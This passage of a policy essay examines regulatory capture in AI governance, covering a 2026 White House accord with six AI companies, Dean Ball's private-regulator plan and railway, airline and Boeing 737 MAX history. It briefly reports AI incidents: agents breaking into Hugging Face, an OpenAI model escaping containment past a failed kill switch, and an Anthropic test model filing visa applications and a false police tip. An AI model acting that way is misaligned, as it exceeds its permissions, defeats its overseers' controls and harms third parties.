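AI companies present privacy tools, measures against bias, evaluation methods and alignment techniques (ways to make a model behave as intended) as answers to public concerns. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that these techniques also have an "ulterior function" of influencing the law. According to Tran and colleagues, the paper concludes that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor the companies.

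One technique they examine is federated learning, which trains a shared model while each user's data stays on that user's device. A company could argue that a law on collecting personal data doesn't apply to it, because the data never leaves the device. The technique does protect privacy to some extent, but a court or regulator should decide whether it meets the purpose of the law.

Likewise, if a company designs a test for dangerous abilities in a frontier model, runs it and publishes a good result, officials may decide they don't need their own. Yew and Judge's argument applies even if the test is good and the researchers are sincere. But it can't show that a particular safety technique is mainly a legal maneuver, because a company that cared only about safety would publish much of the same work. A better sign of a company's motives would be whether it let outsiders choose the test and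 then accepted the result.

### Whether officials can manage without the companies' experts

A regulator that already lacks experts could be unable to do its job if it keeps companies at a distance. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, acknowledges that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate new risks. An agency that avoided such people could miss a real danger or ban something harmless.

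Industry experts can also inform lawmakers and promote their company's interests in the same conversation. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave lawmakers "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company, so lawmakers who refused to listen would have lost that information too.

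Critics answer that officials can learn from companies without letting them decide what counts as safe. A law could require companies to hand over their test results and let government staff examine their models, while the agency kept the final say on which tests to use. The UK AI Security Institute, whose testers reported one of the summer's incidents, offers some evidence that a government can do this technical work, though the institute can test only the models that companies choose to share.

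Keeping officials away from the companies has a drawback, because officials learn about frontier AI through the same contact that Kwak thinks changes their outlook. Mila's brief finds a problem with each of the usual compromises. Temporary postings between companies and government build expertise but raise worries about the revolving door. Regulatory sandboxes, in which officials supervise a trial of a new product, may lead to preferential treatment. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws remedies from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules on how officials and companies deal with each other. Such rules can limit contact such as private dinners more easily than they can stop officials from admiring the companies.

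*Law Proofing the Future* treats officials' reliance on company experts as a reason not to create a new agency. The two camps disagree partly about whether a government can hire and keep enough independent experts. If it can't, giving the agency more power would also give more power to whoever advises it.

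## The view that companies should police themselves with government backing

If a government can't hire enough independent experts, it could leave most of the checking to the companies and support them from outside. People who favor self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, argue that developers know their models best and can change a safety test in days, while an agency might need years. The Trump administration adopted a loose version of this approach in the autumn of 2026. The policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed a stricter version in 2025, in which the government would license private inspectors and companies that passed inspection would be protected from some lawsuits.

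### What six companies promised

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Elon Musk of xAI; Jensen Huang of Nvidia; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

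The commitment fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
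2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Because the first layer applies during training, it could cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

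The third layer requires less of companies than it first appears to, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. If a company planned to review one in every 1,000 of its agents' sessions and did so, an auditor could give it a clean report, even though the company would probably miss a break-in.

Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Say a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires all three and shows customers only the most favorable report, and the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, the chance rises to

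1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then be paid to assess them. Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties and state what they did not examine. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain from such standards, but the accord does leave these questions open.

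The fourth layer depends on directors who are willing to overrule the chief executive. Meta's directors may not be, because Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

The White House announced no way to enforce the AI developers' safety promises, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still have a role, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised audits it never carried out, the FTC could treat that as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and left out the FTC.

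The people involved disagree about whether more should follow the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

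President Biden also began with voluntary promises from AI companies. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them in 2023 as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order, which Trump later rescinded, but Congress did not pass a law to back up the promises.

Researchers later used the companies' public disclosures to score them on their 2023 promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60% overall, but the average score across all the companies for protecting model parameters from theft was 17%, and Meta and Nvidia scored zero on that measure. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but customers and officials had no way to know.

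### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. The name follows an executive order issued on the day of the accord, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). For now the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the government's "super intelligence" includes ordinary spam filters and is far broader than what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

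Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other members are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the Force will handle the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Trump also told it to keep America ahead of the rest of the world and protect Americans' interests. These aims could conflict if a leading model proved dangerous while a Chinese rival was catching up.

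Trump announced the Force on Truth Social, and Congress has not passed a law establishing it. A president can organize officials this way but can't give them new powers to fine companies or ban a model. The members have to rely on their agencies' existing powers, such as the FTC's power to investigate.

The Force faced its first test within a week. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them, and that an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

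The next day, the Force said in a statement to Axios that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the statement, and *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the Force as writing, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The Force described reporting as a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that it specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

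A company that ignored the Force might lose government contracts or face an investigation by one of the members' agencies. That threat could be enough to make a large developer report. But officials can waive a duty that depends on the president's displeasure more easily than one written into law. They could do so for a favored company, and the public might never learn of it.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force was starting work in mid-October, with 120 days to meet its first deadline. That deadline should fall in February 2027. The Force also warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

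### Dean Ball's plan for private regulators

Ball's plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give the government a more formal role. Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. Compute thresholds also missed the first reasoning models, which developers improved with extra training after the main run. Regulating the company would cover its research practices and all its models, including those that only its staff use.

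The system would work as follows:

1. Congress or a state legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. Applicants have to show technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer can ask one of these regulators to certify it, or stay out of the system. The regulator audits the developers it certifies about once a year.
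4. A certified developer gains protection from tort lawsuits, in which injured people sue for damages, when the harm comes from someone else misusing its model.
5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the regulator withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission audits the private regulators and can revoke the license of one that ignores violations.

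If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty 10,000 bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer for damages only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this to phone fraud, whose victims can't sue the phone company. Ball also suggests a weaker version, in which full protection would apply only to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, the protection could end, or courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

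The proposed protection from tort lawsuits would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment and harms outsiders, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Ball's plan would not have blocked that lawsuit. The suit also relies on a California computer-crime law, and the protection covers only torts.

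Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball relies on collective punishment. If the commission revoked a regulator's license, every company that the regulator had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a company $40 million a year in compliance costs, and losing the legal protection would cost the company $1 billion. The company should prefer a stricter regulator if choosing the lenient one raises its yearly chance of losing protection by more than

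$40 million ÷ $1 billion = 4 percentage points

The commission would have to be willing to carry out its threat to revoke a regulator's license. If one regulator certified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate to do that over one company's failure. Developers could then be better protected from lawsuits if they chose a regulator that many companies use rather than a careful one.

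The private regulators would also need staff who understand frontier AI, and some would probably come from the companies. Ball suggests making the regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. One of the plan's main inspirations is a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball discloses that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the system would cover.

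### Why Ball distrusts a central regulator

Ball expects AI companies to influence a central regulator, but is at least as worried that other industries will. AI could threaten the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, groups with a good deal of political influence. A single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice from a chatbot. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and would give the commission no broad power to write rules.

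Ball also objects to giving the government a monopoly on regulation. Competing private regulators could try different methods, and developers could leave one whose rules had become needlessly expensive. But the developers would be the customers, and the people who need protection could not choose the regulator. Competition might lower costs without improving safety, unless the commission could tell whether a regulator's rules cost less because they were efficient or because they were lax.

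The practical objections concern technology, money and trust. Overseeing AI will probably require AI, and government agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also underfund an agency whose purpose it supports. Ball's example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau has lacked money and modern computer systems despite support from both parties. Companies may also not want to share commercial secrets with an agency that could use them in an investigation.

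Ball concedes that, by most accounts, the American and British AI safety institutes had hired capable people. The objection about money also applies to Ball's proposed commission, which would need its own experts to judge the private regulators, though fewer than an agency that tested every model itself.

### What the companies asked for

Some companies had asked for stricter rules than they got. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company could release them. Under that proposal, as under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, officials could find that a model was dangerous but have no power to stop it. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports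 that by September 11, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national legislation. On September 21, it called for technical standards led by the United States.

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. Besides mandatory audits, it proposed that the leading companies slow down together. The reason for doing it together is that a company that slows down alone may simply lose customers to its rivals. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, with these yearly profits:

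| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A earns $8 billion, B earns $8 billion | A earns $2 billion, B earns $10 billion |
| **Company A races** | A earns $10 billion, B earns $2 billion | A earns $5 billion, B earns $5 billion |

Company A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this invented example, they both race and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had slowed down. A binding agreement would solve their problem, but it might break antitrust law. The law exists because companies could use such agreements to profit at their customers' expense. Two phone makers, for example, could raise their profits in the same way by agreeing to stop improving their phones.

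A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a narrow antitrust exemption. The effect on customers depends on what the exemption allows. They would lose little if it only let companies warn one another about break-ins or share safety test results. Ball thinks the fear of an antitrust investigation already discourages such sharing, and wants a neutral body to pass the information between companies. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement to do this.

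An antitrust exemption that let companies agree on when to train or release models would be much riskier, because the companies could use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. Congress could require an official to approve each agreement, but the official would need enough expertise to judge whether a pause was necessary for safety or only helped the companies profit.

The signatories to the White House accord have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. A standard that only the six signatories could afford to meet would also raise the free-market critics' main worry, even if no agency wrote it.

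### Whether self-regulation is capture by design

Critics can argue that this arrangement openly gives the industry the control it would otherwise have to gain by capturing an agency. The companies set the standards, choose the auditors and face no stated penalty. Even the Federal Aviation Administration, which delegated many of its safety checks to Boeing, kept the legal power to ground a plane. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce harm from AI.

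Whether the policy counts as capture depends on why the government chose it, though the reason makes little difference to someone harmed by a badly tested model. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need evidence that the companies pushed the government away from the public interest. Nvidia and Meta had played down the danger, but OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for mandatory rules, which Trump opposed. He believed regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, which could explain the decision without any lobbying.

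Defenders reply that the companies could act quickly. They signed the accord about ten weeks after OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered its agents' activity, while Congress remained deadlocked. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. The argument from speed has some merit, but the companies could sign quickly partly because they did not have to agree on penalties, decide who counts as an independent auditor, or persuade a majority of Congress.

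The other defense of self-policing is that the companies have the expertise. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. Yet the third layer of the accord depends on outsiders doing that. If an evaluator working for Anthropic can assess its controls, one working for the government could too, given the same access and a similar salary. A law could provide the access, though the government may struggle to offer the salary.

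The companies' conduct offers evidence both for and against self-policing. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. A company that cared only about winning the race would probably have done neither. However, the first visa application was more than four months old when Anthropic told the State Department about it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer calls for an internal team with the authority to get problems fixed, but executives could ignore that team too.

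Outside auditors would be harder to ignore if they published their findings or if someone other than the companies chose them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Ball's plan would also go further than the accord, since a public commission would license the auditors and a careless company could lose its legal protection. But the plan requires legislation, so it would lose some of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive.

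## Agencies that shut out competitors: railways and airlines

All these positions rest on predictions about agencies that mostly don't exist yet. Free-market critics usually draw their evidence from two former agencies: the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways from 1887, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines from 1938. Erick Erickson writes in The Alpena News that the board "in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier", meaning a major airline. The airline record supports the critics well, but the railway record is more mixed because the commission often frustrated the railways in its early decades.

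### Why Congress regulated the railways

In the 1880s several railways served each big city, but many small towns had only one. Railways cut their rates between the cities and charged the towns more to make up the money. A farmer could pay more to send grain 100 miles than a merchant paid to send it 500 miles on the same line. Large shippers such as Standard Oil also got secret rebates. Some states tried to control rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate journeys across state lines. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year.

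The act required "reasonable and just" rates, made railways publish them, and banned rebates. A railway could no longer charge more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. The act also banned pools, in which rival railways shared traffic or revenue so that none had a reason to cut its rates. A five-member commission heard complaints but needed the courts to enforce its orders.

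In 1892 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad, was considering a campaign to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised against it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commissioners to share more of the railways' views over time, and to shield the railways from harsher laws. He thought the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it."

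Writers on capture often quote this letter. It shows that a well-connected lawyer thought capture was likely and had a theory of how it would happen. But for some time his forecast looked poor. In May 1897, when Congress was considering a bill to legalize pools, the commissioners said in a statement in the Railroad Gazette that they would oppose any such bill until Congress gave them the power they were "supposed to have". The Supreme Court had just ruled that they could not set rates.

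### Whether the railways wanted the commission

The left-wing historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways were "the most important single advocates" of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. Their pools, which were agreements to keep rates up, kept collapsing because any member could gain by secretly cutting its rates and no court would enforce the agreements. A federal ban on rebates might succeed where pools had failed. Railway executives also preferred one federal law to many state laws, and Kolko found letters and testimony in which they called for a federal law. Free-market economists later adopted his argument, though few shared his politics.

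Other historians objected. Edward Purcell found that merchants, farmers and other businesses had also campaigned for regulation and wanted different things from it. Robert Harbeson argued that railway support for a law did not show that the law worked against the public. Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), blamed the commission for nearly the opposite of capture. He argued that after Congress gave the commission real power over maximum rates in 1906, the commission refused rate increases the railways needed and left them short of capital.

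The critics seem to have the better case about the 1887 act. It banned pools, which many railway executives wanted Congress to make enforceable, and five years later Perkins was still considering how to get rid of the commission. Kolko is more persuasive about some later laws. The Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on rebates and so saved the railways money. But the act also helped small shippers, who had never been offered rebates, and Carpenter and Moss would not count a company's profit from such a law as proof of capture.

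### How the commission came to protect truckers

In 1920 Congress gave the commission power over new railway lines and minimum rates. Jordan (1975) writes in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that few things helped the young trucking industry more than high railway rates. Truckers could undercut the railways and still make money. The railways, state regulators and the commission itself all wanted Congress to regulate trucks too, and it did so in 1935.

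Truckers already in business could keep their routes. A newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing truckers on the route could object that they had room for more freight. Permits became so hard to get that companies bought them from one another and listed them as assets. If any competent trucker could have gotten a permit for the cost of applying, nobody would have paid much more than that for an existing one, so the resale price roughly measures what the closed market was worth.

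In the 1950s courts ruled that poultry was a farm product exempt from the Interstate Commerce Commission's trucking regulations, and economists at the Department of Agriculture found that the cost of trucking it then fell by about a third. Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980, over the objections of the truckers' association, and companies had to write off the value of their permits. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years. Congress abolished the commission at the end of 1995.

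So the commission did end up protecting incumbents, but the clearest beneficiaries were truckers, an industry that barely existed when Olney wrote his letter.

### How the Civil Aeronautics Board closed the airline market

Airlines were losing money in the 1930s, and their trade association lobbied for federal regulation. In 1938 Congress passed an act that required the new regulator to promote the industry as well as supervise it. An airline needed a certificate to carry passengers between states, and the certificate listed the cities the airline could serve. The airline also needed the regulator's approval to change its fares, merge with another airline or abandon a route.

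The airlines don't fit well with Erickson's description of capture as something companies do when they can't repeal a law, since the law itself pointed the board toward protecting them. President Gerald Ford wrote in the 1970s that Congress had wanted to protect an infant industry and that "real competition was intentionally dampened."

The board began with 16 major airlines, and mergers had reduced them to ten by the mid-1970s. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic industry and granted none. The board did admit smaller carriers in separate categories, including 23 "local service" airlines in the 1940s, mainly to fly routes that the major airlines served badly or not at all.

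Established airlines had trouble getting new routes too. John Robson, who chaired the board from 1975 to 1977, recalls in *Airline Deregulation* that the board took eight years to let Continental fly between San Diego and Denver.

### Fares inside California and Texas

The board had no power over an airline that stayed within one state. In California, Texas and later Florida, such airlines flew the same types of jet as the regulated ones, often on the same routes, and set much lower fares. Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977), in *Competition in the Airlines*, debated the comparison at a public forum, where Kennedy gave these examples:

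| Flight within one state | Fare | Flight at the board's fare | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to San Francisco (456 miles) | $32 | Boston to Washington (399 miles) | $56 |
| Dallas to San Antonio | $15 to $25 | Dallas to San Antonio | $41 |
| Miami to Orlando | $18 | Miami to Orlando | $36 |

The California passenger paid 7 cents a mile and the Boston passenger 14.

Kennedy was promoting a bill and presumably chose examples that helped it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made a more systematic estimate in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*. The report built on a 1972 study of 30 busy routes by the economist Theodore Keeler. Keeler took the regulated airlines' own costs and estimated what they would have been if the airlines had put more seats on each plane and filled 60% of them. He then added a normal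 return on capital and found that actual fares were 20% to 95% higher than the total.

GAO corrected some of Keeler's methods and extended the analysis to the whole country. It estimated that average fares between 1969 and 1974 were 22% to 52% too high, depending on the year, and that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The excess would have been only 6% to 39% if the airlines had kept their roomier cabins, so part of the higher fare paid for legroom. Jordan puts the excess at up to 50% to 100%. These estimates are not independent, because they all rely on the experience of the same California airlines.

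The airlines had several answers. Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, pointed out that short flights within a state didn't serve meals, but put the cost of a meal at only about 2% of the ticket price. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny Airlines argued that high fares on busy routes paid for flights to small cities. Kennedy replied that his investigators had checked several airlines' books and found no significant subsidy of this kind. The airlines' trade association published a study warning that deregulation could greatly reduce service, but GAO's *Comments On The Study* found its methods and assumptions often faulty.

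### Why protected airlines made so little money

Robson told the forum that the airline industry had only once in 25 years earned the 12% return that the board allowed. By Stigler's theory, the airlines should have been very profitable, because they had high fares and no new rivals. Their traffic was also growing, by 12.7% a year from 1946 to 1974 according to Jordan's calculations.

Jordan's main explanation is that the board controlled fares but not the number of flights or the quality of service, so the airlines competed on those. Suppose two airlines share a route with 600 passengers a day, the fare is fixed at $50, and each flight costs $1,500. With three flights each, both airlines earn

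(300 × $50) − (3 × $1,500) = $10,500 a day

If one airline adds two flights and passengers spread evenly across all eight, it carries 375 people and makes a profit of $11,250, while its rival's profit falls to $6,750. The rival can then increase its profit by adding two flights as well. Each airline now makes $7,500, and each plane carries 60 passengers instead of the original 100.

The real figures followed this pattern. According to Kennedy, Pacific Southwest Airlines in California put 158 seats on a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, while American Airlines put 121 on the same type of plane and filled 55%. That is about 95 passengers a flight for Pacific Southwest and 67 for American.

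Airline staff may have taken another share of the money. Jordan reports that labor made up 45.7% of the major airlines' operating costs in 1973, but about 26% of Air California's total costs in 1974. Employees could press for higher pay without worrying that a cheaper new airline would put their company out of business. Some of the gap had other causes, since Air California was young and had few long-serving staff, and its employees were probably more productive.

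Closing a market can therefore cost customers a lot without making the protected companies rich. If an AI agency licensed only a few developers, they might spend much of their extra revenue on chips and star engineers, competing to have the best model, so low profits at OpenAI or Anthropic would not prove that the agency was leaving the market open.

California's open competition did not last either. Jordan notes that the state's own regulator had effectively closed the main routes to new airlines by late 1969.

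### How the board helped to end its own powers

Kennedy's subcommittee held hearings in 1975, with the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer as its counsel. The hearings publicized the low fares in California and Texas, and a Bermuda golf holiday that the board's previous chairman had accepted from the airlines. That year the board's own staff recommended in a study that the government phase out its control of routes and fares. In 1976 the board, led by Ford's appointee Robson, asked Congress to reduce its powers.

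President Jimmy Carter then chose Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who had written a standard text on regulation, to chair the board. PBS's *Deregulation* dates the start of American deregulation to 1977, when Kahn began rewriting the airline rules. The board approved deep discounts and began to admit several airlines to a route instead of choosing one. Airlines now had more reason to support a new law, because they were losing their protection whether or not Congress acted, and the law would at least let them drop unprofitable routes. United, the largest airline, supported reform, but most of the others still opposed it in 1977.

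A Senate committee rewrote the bill over eighteen drafting sessions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The final version passed the Senate by 82 votes to 4 and the House by 356 to 6, and Carter signed it in October 1978. The board lost its power over routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and it closed on January 1, 1985.

Capture, or protection written into law, can therefore sometimes be undone. But the airlines had been protected for 40 years, and reform depended on two presidents in a row appointing chairmen who doubted that the board should be regulating the airlines. A president can use the same power to appoint people who favor the industry. Open entry also did not guarantee many competitors. Colodny warned that a few large airlines would dominate, and four now carry most domestic passengers.

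### What carries over to AI

The trucking and airline regulators asked whether the public needed another company, so an incumbent could block a new applicant just by showing that it already served the market. An AI agency would ask whether a company or its model was safe, and OpenAI could not block a rival by arguing that existing companies already met demand. The critics' two main examples are therefore weaker evidence against a safety license than against an agency that deliberately limits the number of companies.

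Before 1978, a new airline needed one agency to find that the public needed its service and another, the Federal Aviation Administration, to certify that it was safe. After 1978 the government required only the safety certificate. Dozens of airlines started up in the next few years, including People Express and America West, so a safety license need not close a market. However, aviation inspectors had decades of experience in judging whether an airline was fit to fly. Officials at an AI agency would have less settled tests and more discretion, so incumbents would have more room to influence them.

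The problem of delay applies more directly to AI. Continental's eight-year wait for a route was expensive, but the route was still there at the end. An AI startup's model might be obsolete after waiting even one year for approval.

The commission's expansion into trucking is also a warning. Developers with licenses for large models would have a reason to ask the agency to cover smaller or open models that competed with theirs. Unlike the railways, they might have a good safety argument, and officials would have to separate that argument from the commercial motive.

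Reformers would also find it harder to show that an AI agency had gone wrong. Airline reformers could point to a $32 fare in California and ask why a similar flight cost $56 elsewhere. GAO noted that studies had found little connection between the board's economic controls and safety, so the airlines could not easily claim that the extra $24 prevented crashes. A federal AI agency would cover every state, and a treaty might cover most of the world, leaving few unregulated companies for comparison. Even if a foreign model were cheaper, an American agency could answer that its rules had prevented a disaster, a claim that would be hard to check.

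## Safety regulators that deferred to the companies they inspected

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, so its failures mostly cost passengers money. An AI agency's main job would be to prevent disasters, so the regulators of aircraft safety, oil rigs and nuclear reactors are a closer comparison. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, officials had left much of the safety checking to the companies. Critics have called other safety regulators too cautious. Flying has also become far safer under the agency that approved the 737 MAX.

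### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

When companies make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires, Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture. The companies gain lower costs rather than protection from competitors. Whether the capture is strong or weak depends on how much good the regulation still does. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, express this as a sum. Capture is strong when

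benefits lost to capture > benefits of honest regulation − costs of regulation

Suppose drilling rules written without industry influence would prevent $10 billion of damage a year and cost $4 billion to follow. Capture is weak unless it destroys more than the $6 billion net benefit. If the uncaptured rules would be valuable enough, an agency could still be worth keeping even if the industry had a great deal of influence over it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at worst.

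Weak capture calls for repairs, and ProMarket adds that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation. Strong corrosive capture is harder to remedy, because abolishing the rules would give the companies what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss therefore count capture as strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new agency and policy. An agency can be better for the public than no regulation but worse than a new agency and policy would be.

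### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some Boeing employees to check parts of a design. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

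The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, is the fullest account of what went wrong. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single broken sensor could activate it.

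Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator. In June 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they called it a new function. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

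Other warnings stayed inside the company. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one raised the danger that it would activate repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns.

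In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let the MCAS software move the plane's tail further at low speeds. The redesign made the software more dangerous, but it was meant to satisfy an FAA requirement on how the plane handled near a stall. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

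Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off the MAX's MCAS software, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The same plane had nearly crashed the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out which switches to turn off. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed for much the same reason, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

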